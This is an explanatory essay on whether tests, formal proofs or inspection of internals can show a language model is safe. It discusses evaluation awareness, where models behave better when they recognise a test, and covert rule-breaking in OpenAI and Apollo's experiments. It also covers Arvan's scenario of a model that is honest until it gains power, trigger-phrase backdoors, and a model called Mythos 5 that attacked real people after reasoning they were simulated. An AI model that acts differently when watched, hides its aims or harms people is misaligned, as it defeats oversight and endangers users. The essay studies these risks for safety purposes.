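In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and to fully control their pollution only during the test. Language models can learn to recognize tests without anyone programming them to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The clues may be simple, such as an invented company with only three emails in its archive, one of which reveals a scandal.

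In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained two reasoning models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Covert actions became much rarer in tests. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the tests. In 2026 Anthropic and AISI disagreed about a similar question, why newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5.

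Evaluation awareness undermines the statistics, because trials that a model recognizes as tests are not a sample of its ordinary conduct. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but otherwise misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks. If it recognizes 99% of tests, only 30,000 of three million trials will show its ordinary conduct. The developer then has a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour and concluding that the rate is below one in a million. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, it will misbehave about ten times a day across a million real tasks.

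Investigators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Developers can likewise build tests from records of real work, or monitor the work itself, though customers may object to either. More realistic tests do not prevent a model from mistaking a real situation for a test. Mythos 5 justified attacking real people by reasoning that they were simulated, so a model that has learned to suspect tests everywhere may be more dangerous in real situations.

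### The argument that no test could be enough

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks the problem is insoluble. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he argues as follows:

1. People can put a language model in an endless variety of situations, so there are endlessly many rules of behaviour that it might have learned.
2. Researchers can observe it in only a tiny fraction of those situations. In particular, they cannot safely observe what it would do with real power over humanity.
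3. Any set of observations fits both good rules and bad ones. "Tell people the truth" and "tell people the truth until I have power over them, then lie" predict exactly the same behaviour until the model gains power.
4. So no research can establish which rule a model has learned until it is too late.

Arvan says this applies to studies of a model's internals as well as to tests of its behaviour. He adds that a model with bad aims would have a reason to hide them, so people would probably discover them only after the model had done harm.

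The third step resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in the 1950s. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. Each is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The observations fit both descriptions, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. People think some rules are much more likely than others before they look at the evidence, and without such judgements they could not learn from experience.

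By the same reasoning, a developer might think a model is unlikely to have learned a rule with an arbitrary exception unless something in training would have produced that exception. This reply is weaker for a model than for an emerald, because a model may have learned to withhold some behaviour until after testing. Poisoning experiments have also produced models that behave normally until a particular phrase appears. But the argument shows only that tests cannot provide certainty. Engineers cannot be certain about a bridge either, so they decide whether to open it by estimating how likely it is to fail.

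Arvan proposes controlling AI as societies control people, with police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour and correct those who misbehave. But such practices also rely on limited evidence. A government that expects a penalty to deter AI systems is generalizing from past cases, and it too could be wrong about a system that behaves well only until it gains power. Deterrence does offer protection without requiring people to know a system's aims, as long as they can still detect misbehaviour and stop the system.

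### What undecidability rules out

Another argument comes from the theory of computation. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can always do this correctly. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program would harm people. Given any harmless program P, one could write a second program that runs P and then does something harmful. The second program does harm only if P stops, so the procedure would also solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such procedure can exist.

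The result applies to procedures that must work for every possible program, but developers only need to check the program they intend to release. A program that only counts to ten will clearly stop, even though no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. People may be unable to find a proof for some programs, but developers can reject those programs, as a civil engineer can reject a bridge design whose loads nobody can calculate.

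Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also questions how far the impossibility extends. Under Rice's theorem, which generalizes Turing's result, no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do. Fox argues that the theorem does not automatically apply to traits of machines, such as being contained or moral, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait is not necessarily impossible. He accepts that certainty about a machine would require a mathematical proof, but thinks it may well be possible to prove that some designs satisfy some of people's wishes, such as being able to switch the machine off.

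A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output can receive only finitely many prompts, so in principle someone could try them all. The main obstacle is the number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10³³ years. Checking such a model completely is therefore impractical unless someone finds a way to cover vast numbers of prompts at once.

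### What proofs can cover

A mathematical proof can do that, because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They showed, for example, that within a stated range of speeds and distances a network would never report that all was clear when another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead. Nobody has a comparable proof that a leading language model respects its users' wishes. The model's size is one difficulty. Another is that a proof needs an exact statement of what it is meant to prove, and Fox expects that stating human wishes precisely enough will itself be hard.

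In 2026 formal proof is more useful for the ordinary software around a model than for the model itself. Suppose every command from a desktop agent has to pass through a short program that can move files but cannot delete them. Engineers could prove that this program never deletes a file, whatever the model requests. The guarantee would hold even if the model had learned harmful behaviour from training data that nobody had read, as long as the operating system worked as assumed and the model had no other way to reach the files. Language models can help write such proofs, and a small program checks every step, so people do not have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

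The guarantee covers only what the engineers thought to specify. An agent that cannot delete a photograph might still save a blank image over it. If the engineers also forbid overwriting, the agent might move the photograph to a folder where nobody will look, or email it to a stranger. Each added restriction makes the agent safer in one specific way but usually less useful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending proofs to a system's effects on the world, using a mathematical model of the world and a precise definition of acceptable outcomes. Such a proof would be only as reliable as the model and the definition, and both would be very hard to write for a family's computer.

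### What a model's internals can reveal

Two systems that follow different rules must differ internally, even if they behave the same way in every test. Anyone who reads a conventional program's code can see a line that makes it start lying on a certain date. Inspecting a language model's internals could, in principle, reveal a similar difference, so Arvan is too quick to dismiss inspection along with testing.

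As of 2026, researchers are far from being able to read a model the way they read code. They label a model's features by looking at texts that activate them. A label based on examples may not fit other cases, which is a limited version of Arvan's complaint. Researchers can check a label by strengthening or suppressing the feature, as OpenAI researchers did when they studied emergent misalignment.

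Developers can also investigate evaluation awareness by inspecting a model's internal activity. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found activity associated with recognizing a test and suppressed it. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that its ordinary results had been somewhat too favourable. A behavioural test could not easily have shown this, because it would have had to be realistic enough to fool the model. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. If they search a model for a hidden aim and find nothing, the aim may be absent or may take a form that their tools cannot detect. Nobody yet knows how often the tools miss one.
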